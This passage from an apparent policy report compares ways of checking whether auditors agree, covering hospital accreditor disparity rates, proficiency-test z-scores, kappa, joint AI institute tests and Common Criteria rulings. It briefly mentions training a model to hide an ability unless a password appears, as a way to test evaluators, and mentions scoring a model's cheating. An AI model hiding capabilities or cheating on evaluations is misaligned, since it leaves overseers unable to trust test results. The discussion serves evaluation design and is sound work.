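| | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2020 (to 4 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals surveyed again | 99 | 40 |
| State inspectors found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| The accreditor had missed at least one | 42 | 18 |
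| Disparity rate | 42% | 45% |
| Omissions as a share of hospitals with a serious deficiency | 88% | 95% |

The rate had been similar before. Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* reports a rate of 46 per cent for 2016, up from 38 and 39 per cent in earlier years.

The last row of the table, which CMS does not use, shows why the disparity rate is easy to misunderstand. A hospital accreditor that recorded no deficiencies anywhere in 2019 would have had a rate of only 48 per cent, not much worse than the actual 42 per cent, because state inspectors found nothing serious at the other hospitals. Accreditors of home health agencies had a far lower rate that year, 8 per cent, mostly because serious deficiencies were rarer. State inspectors found them at 8 of 84 agencies, and accreditors had missed something at 7 of those 8, or 88 per cent, the same share as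 for hospitals.

A fixed limit on the disparity rate can be useless in a sector with few serious deficiencies. When the rate for an accreditor of clinical laboratories reaches 20 per cent, CMS has to re-evaluate its approval of that accreditor. No accreditor of home health agencies could have reached that limit in 2019, even by missing every serious deficiency.

The rate can also make accreditors look worse than they are, because CMS counts a hospital against the accreditor even if it missed only one serious deficiency there. In 2020, state inspectors found serious deficiencies at all five psychiatric hospitals they surveyed again. The Joint Commission had recorded some comparable findings at each hospital but had missed at least one serious deficiency at each, so its rate was 100 per cent.

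### What the disparity rate leaves out

CMS counts an accreditor's finding as comparable even if the accreditor rated the deficiency less serious than the state inspectors did. Under this method, Auditors A and B would count as agreeing about Larkfield, because A listed the late test as a point for improvement. The disparity rate therefore mainly measures whether an accreditor noticed a problem, and shows little about its pass mark.

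Pass marks differ in practice. When CMS reviewed accreditors' survey reports, it found that accreditors had classed some deficiencies as less serious than their own surveyors' notes warranted. CMS found this by reading the files, which suggests that a regulator can't rely on repeat evaluations alone.

The calculation also treats the state inspectors as correct. If an accreditor finds a serious deficiency that the state inspectors overlook, the rate stays the same. To measure how consistent the two are, a regulator would have to count omissions on both sides, and it would need some other way to decide who was right.

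The two teams have not always applied the same text, either. Accreditors wrote their own standards, which had to meet or exceed the federal conditions but not repeat their wording. CMS (2026) attributes some inconsistent results to accreditors' standards or practices, such as telling hospitals in advance when surveyors would arrive. Some of the disparity may therefore come from different rules or from hospitals having time to prepare, rather than from misreadings. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) lists a proposal to make accreditors adopt the wording of the federal conditions as their minimum requirements.

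### What can change in sixty days

The main objection to second surveys is that the hospital may have changed between the two visits. Nurses leave, records fall behind, and staff who prepared for the accreditor may relax afterwards. CMS accepts that this makes an accurate comparison difficult. The regulation therefore counts only deficiencies that one can reasonably conclude were present during the accreditor's survey, but someone still has to make that judgement weeks later.

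The objection is weaker for buildings than for staff. Much of the disparity at hospitals concerned fire safety. In 2019 and 2020, state inspectors cited problems with sprinklers 165 times, and accreditors had missed 53 of them. A hospital rarely loses part of its sprinkler system in two months, although a builder can quickly drill through a fire barrier. But the Joint Commission's disparity rate in 2019 was higher for health and safety (31 per cent) than for the physical environment (23 per cent), so fire safety explains only part of the disparity.

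AI developers would raise the same objection about their working practices, which can change within weeks. They would have less reason to raise it about a model, because a second team can test the same model months later if the developer keeps an exact copy and the team gets access to it.

Small samples are a further weakness. DNV, a competitor of the Joint Commission, advertised that it had by far the lowest disparity rate in 2018. Its rate was 43 per cent in 2019, when state inspectors repeated seven of its hospital surveys, and 67 per cent in 2020, when they repeated nine. Six omissions in nine surveys are compatible with an underlying rate between about 30 and 93 per cent, so the samples are too small to show whether DNV is better or worse than its rivals. CMS publishes a rate only if it is based on at least five surveys, which is a very low minimum.

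### The trial of simultaneous observation

In 2018 CMS began to redesign the process so that observers would accompany the accreditor's team and score its skill, knowledge and performance on a worksheet, instead of surveying the hospital again. The change was partly meant to reduce duplication and the burden on hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS posts compliance survey data, tests streamlined validation process* (2018). The agency had previously tried observation on 20 surveys in 1996 and 1997.

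The trial has been slow to produce results. CMS observed a few dozen surveys in fiscal year 2019 (its documents give both 24 and 30) and paused in August 2019 to study the data. It planned to restart in 2022, as Health Facilities Management's *CMS to restart its validation redesign pilot for 2022* reported, but did not do so until fiscal year 2024. In 2025 it still promised to discuss the outcomes in future reports.

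CMS has nevertheless made the method permanent. A rule published in June 2026, which takes effect a year later, requires direct observation. Accreditors with unacceptable scores will have to submit a public correction plan. CMS had proposed replacing the single disparity rate with a "process" rate and an "outcome" rate, and Medical Laboratory Observer's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* reports that the final rule defines both.

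Observation removes the sixty-day gap, because both teams see the hospital on the same day. But, as in a witnessed assessment, the surveyors may work more carefully when watched. Observation is also less independent than a second survey, in which state inspectors had to find the problems for themselves, because an observer follows the accreditor's team and may never enter a ward that the team skips. Under this design, CMS bases the disparity rate on serious deficiencies that the observers identify, according to the Joint Commission's *Proportion of Deemed Facilities Receiving Validation Surveys*. A fall in the rate could therefore mean that accreditors have improved, that they perform better when watched, or that observers find less than inspectors did. CMS could distinguish between these explanations by keeping some second surveys and comparing the two rates for the same accreditor.

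### Proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, the organiser sends the same item, or identical samples, to every participant. American clinical laboratories must take part in these tests. A laboratory might receive a vial of blood, measure the lead in it and report the result without knowing what the others found. ISO/IEC 17043 sets out what organisers must do, such as making sure the samples are alike.

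The organiser usually scores each result with a z-score:

z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation is the spread the organiser considers normal. By convention, a result is satisfactory if z is from −2 to 2, unsatisfactory if z is at least 3 or at most −3, and questionable if it falls in between.

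Suppose several evaluators test one AI model for its ability to find flaws in industrial control software. The assigned value is a success rate of 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An evaluator that reports 52 per cent gets a z score of (52 − 40) / 5 = 2.4, which counts as questionable. If results follow a normal distribution, about one competent evaluator in 20 will score beyond ±2 by chance, so the organiser should ask this one to look for a cause before judging its competence. A score beyond ±3 would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

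The score depends heavily on the standard deviation. If the organiser calculates it from the participants' own results, and those vary widely, it might come to 12 points. The evaluator that reported 52 per cent would then have a z-score of 1, which is satisfactory, although its work had not changed. An organiser can avoid this by setting the standard deviation beforehand, based on how much spread the users of the results can tolerate.

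### Who can set the assigned value

For lead in blood, the organiser can add a known amount to the sample, have a reference laboratory with better instruments measure it, or use the average of results from a few expert laboratories. If none of these is possible, it can use the average or median of the participants' own results.

Organisers can do something like adding a known amount in some AI tests. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so an organiser could plant an ability and see which evaluators find it. The organiser could also plant a contradiction in a set of company records. These tests show whether evaluators can find planted items, but natural dangers may be harder or easier to find.

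For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows the right answer, and the participants' median is a poor substitute. Suppose five evaluators report success rates of 29, 30, 30, 31 and 52 per cent. The median is 30, so with a standard deviation of 5 the last evaluator gets a z-score of 4.4, which is unsatisfactory. But that evaluator may have found a higher rate because it gave the model better tools and more time. Capability tests often underestimate models, because a careless evaluator is much more likely to miss an ability than to find one that doesn't exist. Scoring against the median would then penalise the most skilful evaluator and encourage it to try less hard next time.

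When an exercise concerns what a requirement means, no instrument can supply the assigned value. If an organiser asked ten auditors whether Larkfield "substantially complied", the majority answer would only show what most of them think. If a body with the authority to interpret the law has already ruled on a similar case, the organiser can use that ruling to set the assigned value. Without a ruling, the exercise can still measure how far the auditors disagree.

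### Agreement on passes and failures

Z-scores only work for numerical results, and many evaluations end in a pass or a failure instead. The simplest measure for these verdicts is the share of cases on which two evaluators agree, but it can be misleading when most developers pass. For example, if Auditors A and B judge the same 100 developers and each fails a different five, they agree on 90% of cases but on none of the failures.

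| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 cases out of 100, which sounds reassuring. But if each had given out the same number of passes and failures at random, they would still have agreed on about 78, since 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts this expected agreement:

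kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call a value of 0.32 "fair", which seems generous for two auditors the public relies on to catch unsafe developers. Of the 20 developers that at least one auditor failed, both auditors failed only five.

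Kappa depends on how common failures are, so a regulator should be wary of comparing a kappa from one industry with a kappa from another. If A and B had both passed 43 developers, both failed 42 and split the other 15 as before, they would again have agreed on 85 cases, but kappa would have been about 0.70. Kappa is also undefined if both auditors pass everyone, because the formula then divides zero by zero. That could easily happen with a duty like the labelling of paid posts, where all eight platform audits found compliance.

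A regulator should therefore publish the whole table along with any summary of it. The table also shows the direction of the disagreements, which kappa does not. A passed ten developers that B failed, and B passed five that A failed. A may be more lenient than B, although a split of ten to five could well be due to chance.

### Joint tests by government AI institutes

Governments have begun to test the same AI models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Its members are public bodies that evaluate AI, so they resemble laboratories in a proficiency test more than commercial auditors.

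The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, ability to answer in several languages, and hallucinations, in this case claims that a supplied text did not support. Anyone can download this model, so each institute could in principle test an identical copy, which makes the model good for comparing results. Identical copies can still behave differently if the institutes run them with different software or compress them to save memory.

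Singapore's institute led the second exercise, in February 2025, with participants from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. They tested the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. Both human reviewers and an AI model graded the answers.

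The network reported that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that the AI grader's reliability also varied. It called for translations that fit the local culture, more rigorous testing of the instructions given to AI graders, and clearer guidelines for human graders. Each recommendation addresses a different reason, besides the model itself, that results can differ. A clumsy translation can turn a dangerous request into a harmless one. An AI grader may misjudge an answer in a language it handles badly. Human graders may disagree about what counts as harmful, for example when a model refuses a request but then gives half of the information anyway. Only this last problem concerns how people read a standard, and a better guideline could resolve it.

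The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. A group led by Singapore's institute looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain's looked at cybersecurity. The groups used tasks from public tests and both downloadable and closed models. They focused on how to run such tests rather than on the results.

These exercises are the closest thing to proficiency testing that frontier AI has, but they were meant to improve methods and did not grade the institutes against an assigned value. In the language exercise, a gap between the French and Telugu results could come from the model, the translation or the graders, so it can't show which institute evaluated well. Finding that out would require several institutes to test the same model in the same language without seeing one another's results.

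### Noise, apparatus and misreading

When two evaluations of an AI model give different results, a regulator needs to find out why before concluding that an evaluator misread the standard. The model may have answered differently by chance, the evaluators may have tested it with different prompts, settings or software, or they may have interpreted the standard differently.

Noise alone can produce opposite verdicts. Suppose again that a rule requires extra safeguards at a success rate of 20 per cent or more, and that the model's true rate is 24 per cent. If two evaluators each make 50 attempts with identical methods, each has about a one in five chance of seeing fewer than ten successes and wrongly concluding that the model needs no extra safeguards. They will therefore reach opposite verdicts about a third of the time, even though both understand the standard perfectly. With 1,000 attempts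 each, they would hardly ever disagree.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the effects of noise and apparatus on a task that British officials might give to AI. She had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to the prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. To measure noise, she ran the same setup five times. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78 per cent of labels, even though she had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible.

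Yorke compared eight reasonable setups to see how the choice of setup affected the results. Some gave the model examples, for instance, and others asked it to explain its reasoning. All eight agreed with the human coders on between 68 and 70 per cent of questions, so an evaluator that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen little difference between them. But at least two of the setups gave different labels on 24.3 per cent of the questions. That figure covers eight setups at once, so the 2.78 per cent noise should be compared with the differences between pairs of setups instead. Each of the seven alternatives differed from the main setup on 5.0 to 11.6 per cent of labels, which is roughly two to four times the noise.

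Even that comparison is uncertain. Yorke ran the repeats about five months after the other tests and used a model name that OpenAI can switch to a different version. Some of the difference might therefore come from a model update.

The setups also agreed on many answers that may be wrong. All eight gave the same label to 908 questions, but the human coders had chosen a different label for 191 of these, or 21 per cent. The coders may be wrong about some of the 191. If each setup had made mistakes on 30 per cent of questions independently of the others, all eight would have been wrong together on fewer than one question in the whole set. But they all used the same model, much as the auditors in the earlier example shared a training manual.

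A few of the disagreements resemble those between Auditors A and B. In 2006 an MP asked for help for women facing domestic violence and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of the setups filed the question under law and crime, while the other three setups chose social welfare. Yorke considers both labels reasonable. A rule about questions that cover two topics would settle this disagreement, whereas running the model again would not.

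The apparatus can affect results much more than it did in Yorke's study. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test where a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. Each score came from a different harness, which is the software that presents the tasks to a model and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

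Both scores are valid. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare models from different developers, because every model gets the same harness. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with its developer's own tools. If evaluators in a proficiency test chose their own harnesses, one of them could get a poor z-score for a sound measurement.

A regulator can separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time.

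| Cause | How to isolate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One evaluator repeats the test and changes nothing | GPT-4o changed 2.78% of its labels between unchanged runs |
| Apparatus | Change only the setup around the model | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another |
| Reading | Keep the transcripts and change only the rule for judging them | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating |

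An evaluator's choice of testing tools can depend on how it interprets the standard. If a standard requires developers to measure "the model's capabilities", one evaluator may test the model in a common harness, while another tests it with the best tools available to an attacker. The two would report different results, and the regulator could not explain the difference by checking their software. It would have to ask each evaluator what it thought the requirement was for.

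### One file for every evaluator

The easiest way to isolate how evaluators read a standard is to give them all the same completed file of evidence. Measurement noise and differences in test setup then can't explain why their verdicts differ. Nobody needs access to a developer's model, and the file can describe a fictional company.

For example, a regulator could send ten auditors three versions of Larkfield's file, in which the last safety test finishes one day, nine days or ninety days after release. Each auditor would give a verdict with reasons. If an auditor passes the first version and fails the other two, the longest delay it accepts is between one and nine days. The regulator could also vary whether the late test measured something important, which would show whether the auditors care about the length of the delay or about what the developer did not know at release.

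Auditors would know that this was an exercise and might be stricter than they are with paying clients. The exercise also leaves out gathering evidence, so an auditor could judge the file very well and still miss a late test at a real company. Second surveys of hospitals catch this kind of omission.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes to remove differences between assessors' results in advance by writing the rules of a security assessment as a computer program. An assessor looks at specified records, such as software settings and test logs, and scores each safeguard from 0 to 3. The program then uses the scores to calculate how feasible each type of attack is. Anyone who enters the same scores under the same version of the rules gets the same result. But two assessors might still score a safeguard differently. People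 also decide which safeguards count against which attack, and if they get that wrong, every assessment will contain the same mistake.

The pattern of verdicts on a common file can help a regulator decide what to do next. If nine auditors fail the nine-day version and the tenth passes it after overlooking the release date, the tenth needs better procedures. If six pass it and four fail it, and all ten noticed the delay and gave sensible reasons, the regulator needs to rule on what the requirement means, because retraining the four would only impose the majority's reading.

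## Deciding what a disputed requirement means

When six careful auditors pass Larkfield and four equally careful ones fail it, someone has to decide whether the late safety test broke the company's promise. An interpretation ruling is a published decision by a competent body on what a requirement means. Several bodies might give an answer, but some answers have more force than others.

| Who answers | What they can do | Who has to follow the answer |
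|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Amend the law | Everyone the law covers, normally from a future date |
| Court | Decide what the law means in a dispute | The parties, and in practice anyone who expects a similar case |
| Regulator | Make a binding rule if the law allows it, or publish guidance | Everyone, if it is a rule. Guidance binds nobody, but shows what the regulator is likely to enforce |
| Standards committee | Correct or explain its own standard | Anyone who must use the standard under a law, a contract or a certification scheme |
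| Accreditation body | Tell evaluators how to apply the standards within their accreditation | The evaluators it accredits |
| Evaluators | Agree on a common reading | Nobody, though members tend to follow it |

Courts make the final decision on what a law means, but only when someone brings a dispute. If Auditor A passes Larkfield, neither of them has a reason to sue. A regulator can decide what the requirement means sooner, at the risk that a court will later disagree. In the United States this risk has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

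An accreditation body's answer reaches evaluators quickly because they can't work without accreditation. In February 2026, for example, European Accreditation (2026), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, adopted resolutions on how to describe the scope of a certificate and when an accreditation may refer to a draft standard. Such resolutions can make evaluators more consistent, but they can't settle what a statute requires of a developer.

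Larkfield's case is further complicated because the disputed word comes from its own safety framework. The company can rewrite the sentence for next year, but it shouldn't be able to decide what last year's version meant, since a developer that has just missed a deadline will naturally prefer a reading under which it met the deadline. Someone else has to decide how customers and officials could reasonably have understood the promise.

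### How a laboratory's question becomes a ruling

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A developer hires a laboratory to test its product. A certification body, traditionally part of a government, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. NIAP CCEVS's *The Interpretations Process* describes the steps the American scheme used in 2004 to turn one laboratory's question into a rule for every laboratory.

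1. Question. The laboratory, its client or the scheme's own validator, who oversees the evaluation, writes an "observation request". It goes to the scheme through the validator.
2. Quick answer. The scheme replies within eight days. Its decision binds that evaluation and no other.
3. Appeal. Whoever asked the question can appeal to the scheme's director. The appeal has to cite supporting passages and propose an acceptable alternative. The director consults those involved and upholds or revises the decision.
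4. Review. A board examines every decision, including those that nobody appealed, for technical soundness and consistency with earlier ones. If the criteria themselves are clear enough, the board may publish the answer as a numbered precedent for later evaluations to consider.
5. National interpretation. If the wording of the criteria is at fault, a second board drafts an interpretation and publishes it for comment. It revises the draft until it has a final version. Once the scheme's managers approve this, it applies to all later evaluations in the country.
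6. International ruling. The scheme sends its interpretation to the international board that maintains the criteria. If the national board cannot find an answer because the problem is too fundamental, it sends the question instead.

The international board's rulings eventually became part of the standard. The Common Criteria Portal, the participating countries' website, lists numbered rulings on versions 2.1 and 2.2 that went into version 2.3.

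The procedure's main strength is that it separates the quick answer given to one laboratory from the general answer. The laboratory can continue its work after eight days, and a hasty answer does not bind anyone else. The weakness is that two laboratories could get different quick answers to the same question before anyone noticed. The review board met only twice a quarter, so an inconsistency might last for weeks.

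### Recent rulings

Much of this work now takes place in international groups of developers, laboratories and government schemes. Each group writes detailed requirements for one type of product and must have an interpretation team before its requirements can be used. *Interp Flow*, a guide to running these teams, recommends that each organisation have one vote, however many people it sends. A team can reject a request or issue a decision itself if the change does not affect the meaning of the requirements. For anything larger, it recommends a decision to the whole group, and the guide suggests requiring at least 66 per cent of the vote.

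Three cases from the group for network devices, such as routers, show the questions laboratories and developers ask. The first concerned a test of encrypted connections that required the evaluator to alter a secret key, send it to the device and check whether the device refused to resume an earlier session. A laboratory pointed out that this was impossible because, under the protocol used, each side works out the key itself and never sends it. The laboratory proposed three alternatives. According to Network iTC's *Correction of FCS_TLSS_EXT.1.4, Test 4* (2024), the team reworded the test to alter one of them, the ticket that identifies the earlier session.

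Without that ruling, each laboratory would probably have made up its own test, and three laboratories might have run three different tests under the same name. But the team did not explain why it preferred the ticket. The laboratory had warned that this option might occasionally let a session resume by accident, and the team did not address that warning in its published reasons.

The second case was a request for leniency. Network devices must limit repeated failed logins, but an attacker must not be able to lock out every administrator by entering wrong passwords. Keeping a local login available is one accepted solution. Someone asked whether a reboot that clears the lockout would also be acceptable. In Network iTC's *Clarification on FIA_AFL.1 Application Note 118 regarding reboot-based lockout recovery* (2025), the team refused because agreeing would "essentially waive" the requirement.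 It suggested that such a drastic change belonged in a future version.

The third case is a request from a developer, Cisco. In *Request for Network Device Interpretation*, Knowles (2026) wrote on Cisco's behalf that the new version of the requirements named only the latest American standard for digital signatures. She asked the team to allow the previous standard too, arguing that it was no weaker and that the sudden switch made the transition harder. The resolution allows either standard. Yet under the request form's instructions, applicants should ask about existing requirements and not propose changes, and allowing a second standard looks much more like a change than an explanation.

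The distinction between interpreting a requirement and amending it matters because the people who vote include the developers whose products must pass. A concession labeled a clarification could avoid the larger vote needed for an amendment. This group publishes each request next to the answer, which at least lets outsiders see who asked for what.

The international board keeps its own list of rulings on the current criteria. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) has grown to 263 pages. Each entry describes a problem, gives a resolution and marks it as mandatory, recommended or still open, so a laboratory knows how much freedom it has. Many entries correct a cross-reference, but others affect verdicts. For example, one list of two conditions for including a security requirement had no "and" between them, so a reader could have thought that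 either was enough. The board inserted the word and made the correction mandatory.

### How countries check one another's schemes

Countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. If one country's scheme read the criteria leniently, developers could get a certificate there and use it in all the others. The ND iTC, the group for network devices, therefore distinguishes guidance from mandatory technical documents. Guidance covers areas where countries do not need to recognise each other's work. An evaluation within the scope of a mandatory document must follow it, and the resulting certificate is recognised in the other countries.

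Members also examine how each scheme works in practice. *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), a guide by the Swedish government's certification body, CSEC, describes two checks. When a country wants to start issuing recognised certificates, a team from other members carries out a shadow certification, visiting to discuss at least two certifications with the people doing them. Existing members undergo periodic assessments, in which a visiting team may review at least one certificate from each private certification body, interview its staff and inspect its premises.

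These checks examine how evaluators read the standards more directly than the peer evaluation of accreditation bodies does, because the assessors discuss actual products with the staff who certified them. An assessor from another scheme might notice that the Swedes accept a kind of evidence that her own scheme rejects. But one or two certificates are a small sample, and the assessors do not send the same product through two countries' schemes to compare the verdicts.

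The EU has introduced its own Common Criteria scheme, and since 27 February 2026 national certification bodies in the EU may no longer issue new certificates under their old schemes. Private bodies have taken over the work, but the Recognition Arrangement requires a government to perform or supervise certification. In Sweden, the government body therefore licenses private certifiers and laboratories that want worldwide recognition for their certificates. Applicants submit a complete pilot certification, including the laboratory's technical report.

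The Swedish authority then reviews each certificate for which a private body wants the international mark. If it finds a problem, it refuses the mark, though the certifier can appeal. The EU certificate remains valid, so a product could be certified in Europe but not recognized under the arrangement because two bodies disagreed about the same evidence. This would be awkward for the developer, but it would make the disagreement visible.

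### When auditors filled the gap

Auditors under the Digital Services Act had no such procedure for their questions. In particular, the Act does not specify what they should do when the European Commission is already investigating the platform. The European Contact Group, an industry group representing large accounting firms including EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, addressed this in a position paper. It advised auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission was investigating.

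The advice had the most effect on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as those to public health or civic debate. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert counted four platforms whose first-round auditors disclaimed an opinion on these duties: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Auditors also left some duties unrelated to systemic risk without a conclusion. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook, according to Holznagel, and KPMG skipped six at TikTok.

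EY's stated reason was that the investigations might present "potentially significant contrary evidence". This concern is serious because the Commission can demand internal documents and may have heard from whistleblowers whom the auditor has never met. An auditor that gave Facebook a clean result could look foolish or worse a few months later. Albert suspects the real motive was fear of liability.

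Holznagel finds no legal basis for the gaps, because Article 37 tells auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for duties under investigation. He rejects three possible excuses. A platform may remove sensitive information from the published report, but this does not excuse the auditor from assessing compliance. Auditors could refuse if the platform did not cooperate, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Companies have only limited protection against incriminating themselves, and the auditors did not raise this defence.

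He also argues that an investigation should lead to more testing. Under the Commission's audit rules, an auditor with reasonable doubts about compliance must perform tests, and outside warnings can raise such doubts. He counts the opening of an investigation as one of those warnings.

The auditors' argument about unseen evidence is also a much stronger reason to withhold a positive conclusion than a negative one. Evidence the Commission holds could easily overturn a finding that Facebook manages its risks well, but it is less likely to overturn a finding of failure based on a platform's own records. An auditor could also examine the duty, give a conclusion, and warn readers that the Commission may hold further evidence, which would protect them from false confidence.

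FTI Consulting did not follow the group's advice and gave conclusions on X's risk duties while an investigation was open. These were the only negative conclusions any auditor gave on Articles 34 and 35 in the first round. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

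One of FTI's objections depended on how it interpreted Article 34. X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people, and it treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought the policy might also create risk, because the posts stay up, and expected X to assess both effects. The Commission or a court might read Article 34 differently, but FTI had at least disclosed its reading, so they could accept or reject it.

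X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the Act requires, and the risk that the Commission would contradict FTI. For the second round, published in November 2025, X hired BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and withheld conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X. A withheld conclusion does not count as negative, so the change may explain a little of the fall in negative conclusions that KPMG found between the two rounds.

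Albert calls this hitting the reset button. He believes X chose a firm it could expect to stay silent, and BDO's membership of the group did make its position predictable. But his evidence for the motive is the order of events, and a platform can have good reasons to change auditors. The Act does not require continuity, and some other EU audit regimes make companies rotate auditors to keep the two from becoming too close. A client may also want a lower price or more expertise. FTI had lacked the resources to complete one of its planned tests at X. AliExpress changed auditors in the same round, although its first auditor, KPMG, had issued disclaimers, not negative conclusions, on systemic risk.

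Whatever X's motive, the change let a dispute about Article 34 drop out of the next audit unresolved. According to the recitals of the European Commission's audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), an auditor's risk analysis should draw on previous audits. A stricter version could require the new auditor to state whether it agrees with each earlier negative finding, disagrees, or lacks the evidence to judge. American listed companies already have to disclose certain disagreements with an auditor they replace.

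The Commission could also have ended the uncertainty by telling auditors whether such disclaimers are acceptable, but according to Albert, it had not formally done so by December 2025. That month, it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, two years after it opened the investigation. It had not yet ruled on X's management of systemic risks. If auditors also withhold conclusions during court appeals, as Albert fears they might, a duty could go unaudited for years. The third round of reports, due around the end of 2026 on the annual cycle, should show whether BDO gives conclusions on duties the Commission has already ruled on.

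### Detailed rulings or broad principles

The Common Criteria uses detailed rulings, which make verdicts comparable because every laboratory alters the same ticket and looks for the same response. The Digital Services Act relies on broad principles, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks. A broad principle can cover a product that nobody had imagined when the law passed, but each auditor has to work out what it requires.

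Detailed rulings take a lot of upkeep. The Common Criteria board answered several questions about its 2022 text in December 2023 and revised the answers in October 2025. Separate rulings can also take years to reach the main document. NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025) lists versions from April 2016, March 2019 and October 2021 that incorporated earlier clarifications or decisions. Laboratories could use the rulings before they were incorporated, but had to find them first. An AI developer might release several models between two such versions.

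Evaluators are often accused of ticking boxes when rules are detailed, and the platform audits suggest that vague duties can have the same effect. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. Checking for a policy was safer than asking whether a particular launch should have triggered an assessment. Albert points out that the auditors could have asked this, but would then have had to say what "critical" means.

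The audit rules encourage such caution. Under their recitals, if a platform complies according to its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks on those benchmarks, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who thinks a benchmark is far too weak might therefore feel obliged to pass the platform. Holznagel's view that the law itself must be the criterion fits the Act better, but a timid auditor could cite the recital to justify a pass.

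In Larkfield's case, a detailed ruling might require every test to finish at least 24 hours before release. Auditors A and B would then agree, but Larkfield could finish a test 25 hours before release, ignore the result and still comply. A principle that results must be available in time to inform the decision would rule this out, but the auditors might disagree about whether a tired manager who received 400 pages the night before had been informed.

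A regulator could combine the two by stating the principle and adding decided cases. It might rule that a test nine days late is a breach, that prompt reporting can cure the breach, and that a test that only repeats an earlier one does not count. Auditors would still have to judge new cases, but they could compare them with the old ones and explain any difference. The American Common Criteria procedure uses precedents in a similar way. This approach suits a field with few developers, where writing detailed rules for every situation would take more effort than deciding the few that arise.

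Past rulings can mislead if the facts change. A ruling about a chatbot may not fit an agent that runs on its own for a week, so each ruling should give its reasons and perhaps a review date. The resolution of the encryption test would be a poor model because it gives no reasons, so a laboratory with a slightly different protocol cannot tell why the team chose the ticket.

### Who interprets the rules for AI

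In the EU, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, is the main source of interpretations for those models. Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 address when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, a question of scope much like the one about Larkfield's retrained model. As a rough test, the company takes on those duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, but a developer that ignores them risks a dispute with the body that can fine it.

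For high-risk systems, the work is divided among more bodies. The AI Board, which represents the member states, can issue opinions and recommendations. In 2025, the Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group jointly answered questions about how the AI Act and the medical device rules apply together. Notified bodies also have their own coordination group, but it cannot bind them.

A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is responsible for most of the technical detail. Once the Commission has published references to the committee's harmonised standards, systems that meet them are presumed to comply with the law, so the committee can in practice set pass marks that the legislature left open. Delays in its work were a major reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

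Until a standard is final, evaluators may have only a draft to work from. European Accreditation's resolutions restrict the use of drafts in accreditation. For standards that cover particular products or tests, an accreditation may mention a draft only as a method that the evaluator has developed and validated itself. Two evaluators could therefore develop different methods from the same draft and both have valid accreditation.

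Under the EU's cybersecurity scheme, evaluators can use guidelines while they wait for a final text. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes guidelines that a group of national authorities has endorsed as a step towards later "state-of-the-art" documents. The authorities can learn from evaluators' experience with the guidelines before they settle the text. AI standards could develop the same way, provided evaluators report where a guideline failed.

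AI evaluators still have no equivalent of the binding decision that the Common Criteria laboratory received in eight days. The European Commission runs a service desk for questions about the AI Act, but its replies are informal. California's Government Operations Agency could answer such questions in its rules. In Illinois, Auditors A and B would apparently have nobody to ask what "substantially complied" means unless the state appoints a body before its audits begin in 2028.

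## What regulators are allowed and able to see

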